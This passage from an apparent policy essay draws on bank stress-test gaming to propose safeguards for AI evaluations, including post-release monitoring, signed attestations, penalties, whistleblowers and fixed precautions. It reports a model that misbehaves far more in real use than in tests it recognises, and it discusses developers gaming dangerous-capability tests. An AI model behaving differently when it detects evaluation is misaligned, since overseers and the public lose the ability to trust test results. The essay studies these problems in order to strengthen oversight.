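In the earlier example, a model misbehaved in 5% of real tasks but only 0.2% of test runs, because it recognized most of the tests. A reviewer who examined 1,000 real tasks would expect to find about 50 cases of misbehavior, compared with two based on the test rate. Reviewing real use is especially valuable here because more artificial tests can't solve the problem. The comparison assumes that the reviewer can recognize misbehavior and that the real tasks offer as many opportunities for it as the test did.

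The EU code requires signatories to keep monitoring a model after release. As part of this, they give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning where available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Testing this last version helps evaluators tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it. The code and California's SB 53 also require developers to report serious incidents.

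Developers control most of the evidence, because they hold the records of how people use their models. A developer that doesn't look for misbehavior will have little to report. Outside reviewers could examine a random sample of records, but these contain people's medical questions, private messages and company secrets. Having another AI model screen the sample would expose less of this information to human readers, though it would miss some misbehavior.

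Observation is also a poor way to learn about rare disasters. If a model would help to make a biological weapon once in 100 million conversations, a review of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it, and the first case might be detected too late. Tests before release are still essential for these risks, and developers should keep old weights for retesting.

### Signed statements and penalties

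A developer's statement about how it tested its model has to be specific to be useful, because a general claim to have tested responsibly is almost impossible to prove false. The statement should cover how many versions the developer tested, how many attempts it allowed, which tools it used, how it searched the training data for test questions, and whether it left out any results. An executive who signs the statement has a personal reason to ask the engineers whether it is true.

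The Federal Reserve applied this idea to stress test data in 2016, when it began requiring the chief financial officers of the largest and most complex banks to attest to what their banks report. An attestation can deter a bank from reporting false data, but not from selling shares on a day that helps its results, because the data would still be accurate. According to Barr, supervisors dealt with the macro hedges of the late 2010s through ordinary supervision. There is no good evidence on how far penalties would have deterred banks from using those hedges.

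The size of the penalty matters as much as the signature. If gaming costs an AI developer $1m and avoids a delay that would cost $90m, and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to exceed $890m to outweigh the gain. California's limit for a false statement about catastrophic risk is $1m per violation, which by itself would be far too little even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is $600m for a company with $20bn in sales, which would be enough if the chance of detection were at least 15%.

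Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection without any access to the model beyond what their jobs already give them. The public learned of the proposed share swap because someone sent a memo to Risk.net. SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks, and a regulator could extend such protection to reports of misleading tests.

Heavy penalties can also discourage developers from measuring their own models' faults. If Anthropic's voluntary figures on evaluation awareness had led to a fine, other developers might not measure it in their models. Regulators should therefore punish false or incomplete statements, but not bad results that developers report honestly. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Victims would not have to prove that anyone gamed a test, but liability applies only after harm has occurred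 and if someone can trace it to the model.

### Lower stakes

Barr's proposal to separate capital requirements from the stress test would lower *v*, because a smaller projected loss would no longer free any capital.

Barr traces part of the problem to 2020, when the stress capital buffer tied banks' capital requirements directly to their stress test results. Before that, the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's plan for paying out capital because of its test result or weaknesses in its planning. The new formula was more predictable but left less room to consider an individual bank's circumstances.

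The Federal Reserve has run some tests that do not directly affect banks' capital requirements. Under Barr, who became vice chair for supervision in 2022, it ran additional scenarios, including stagflation (high inflation in a weak economy) and the failure of large nonbank counterparties. These covered risks that the main scenario missed, and banks could not reduce their capital requirements by preparing for them.

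The drawback is that *v* also rewards real improvement. Suppose a bank can cut its projected loss by $1bn either by gaming, at a cost of $20m a year, or by actually reducing its risk, at a cost of $60m. Ignoring penalties, its yearly profit from each choice depends on what the better result is worth:

| Value of the better result | Profit from gaming | Profit from reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | $80m | $40m |
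| $40m | $20m | −$20m |
| $10m | −$10m | −$50m |

When the stakes fall from $100m to $40m, the bank no longer gains from reducing risk but still gains from gaming. Gaming stops only when the stakes fall much further. If the supervisor instead keeps the stakes at $100m and raises the cost of gaming to $80m, for example with a longer date window, reducing risk becomes more profitable than gaming. A modest reduction in stakes can therefore be worse than none, and a supervisor should first try to make gaming more expensive.

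Evidence from Europe also suggests that lower stakes don't end gaming. The EU test has had no pass mark since 2016, and its results are less closely tied to capital. Yet banks raised their capital ratios temporarily before the 2021 and 2023 tests and probably tailored some of their models. They care about investors and supervisors as well as the formula. Barr wants to keep publishing each bank's result, so US banks would have some of the same motives.

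Under Barr's plan, the results would still affect capital indirectly. If they repeatedly showed that the fixed requirements were too high or too low, the Federal Reserve would revise the requirements for all banks. One bank's result would barely influence that decision, so a bank would have little reason to game the test. But Barr would also let the Federal Reserve impose individual requirements in exceptional cases, based partly on the test. The weakest banks would still have a lot to gain from a better result, and in the EU the weakest banks prepared most.

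The plan would change little for banks already at the 2.5% floor. The main loss would be at banks above the floor, including the largest trading banks. For them, the proposed trading requirement would have to reflect risk about as well as the stress test does, and Barr acknowledges that the requirement needs more analysis. The case for separation is strong if the Federal Reserve can design such a requirement, but much weaker otherwise.

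We can learn little from the 2026 test about how banks behave when a test doesn't count. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the results left buffers unchanged. But the Board voted for this freeze only in February, after the dates on which the test measured the banks' positions. Banks that wanted to prepare had probably already done so.

The UK's AI Security Institute already runs low-stakes tests, since it can't block a release. That may be one reason developers agree to give it access.

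The closest AI equivalent to Barr's fixed buffer would be a set of precautions required for every large model regardless of its test scores, such as strong protection against theft and filters on dangerous biology. A developer then couldn't avoid the filters with a low score on a virology test. The EU's AI Act already uses a similar trigger, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

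Precautions fixed by model size would burden some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones, and developers could train models just below the size limit. Regulators would also need the power to demand more precautions when a test reveals an exceptional danger. That power would again give developers a reason to hide the result, especially for the most dangerous models. Held-out questions and outside testers would therefore be most needed in the high-stakes tests that remain.
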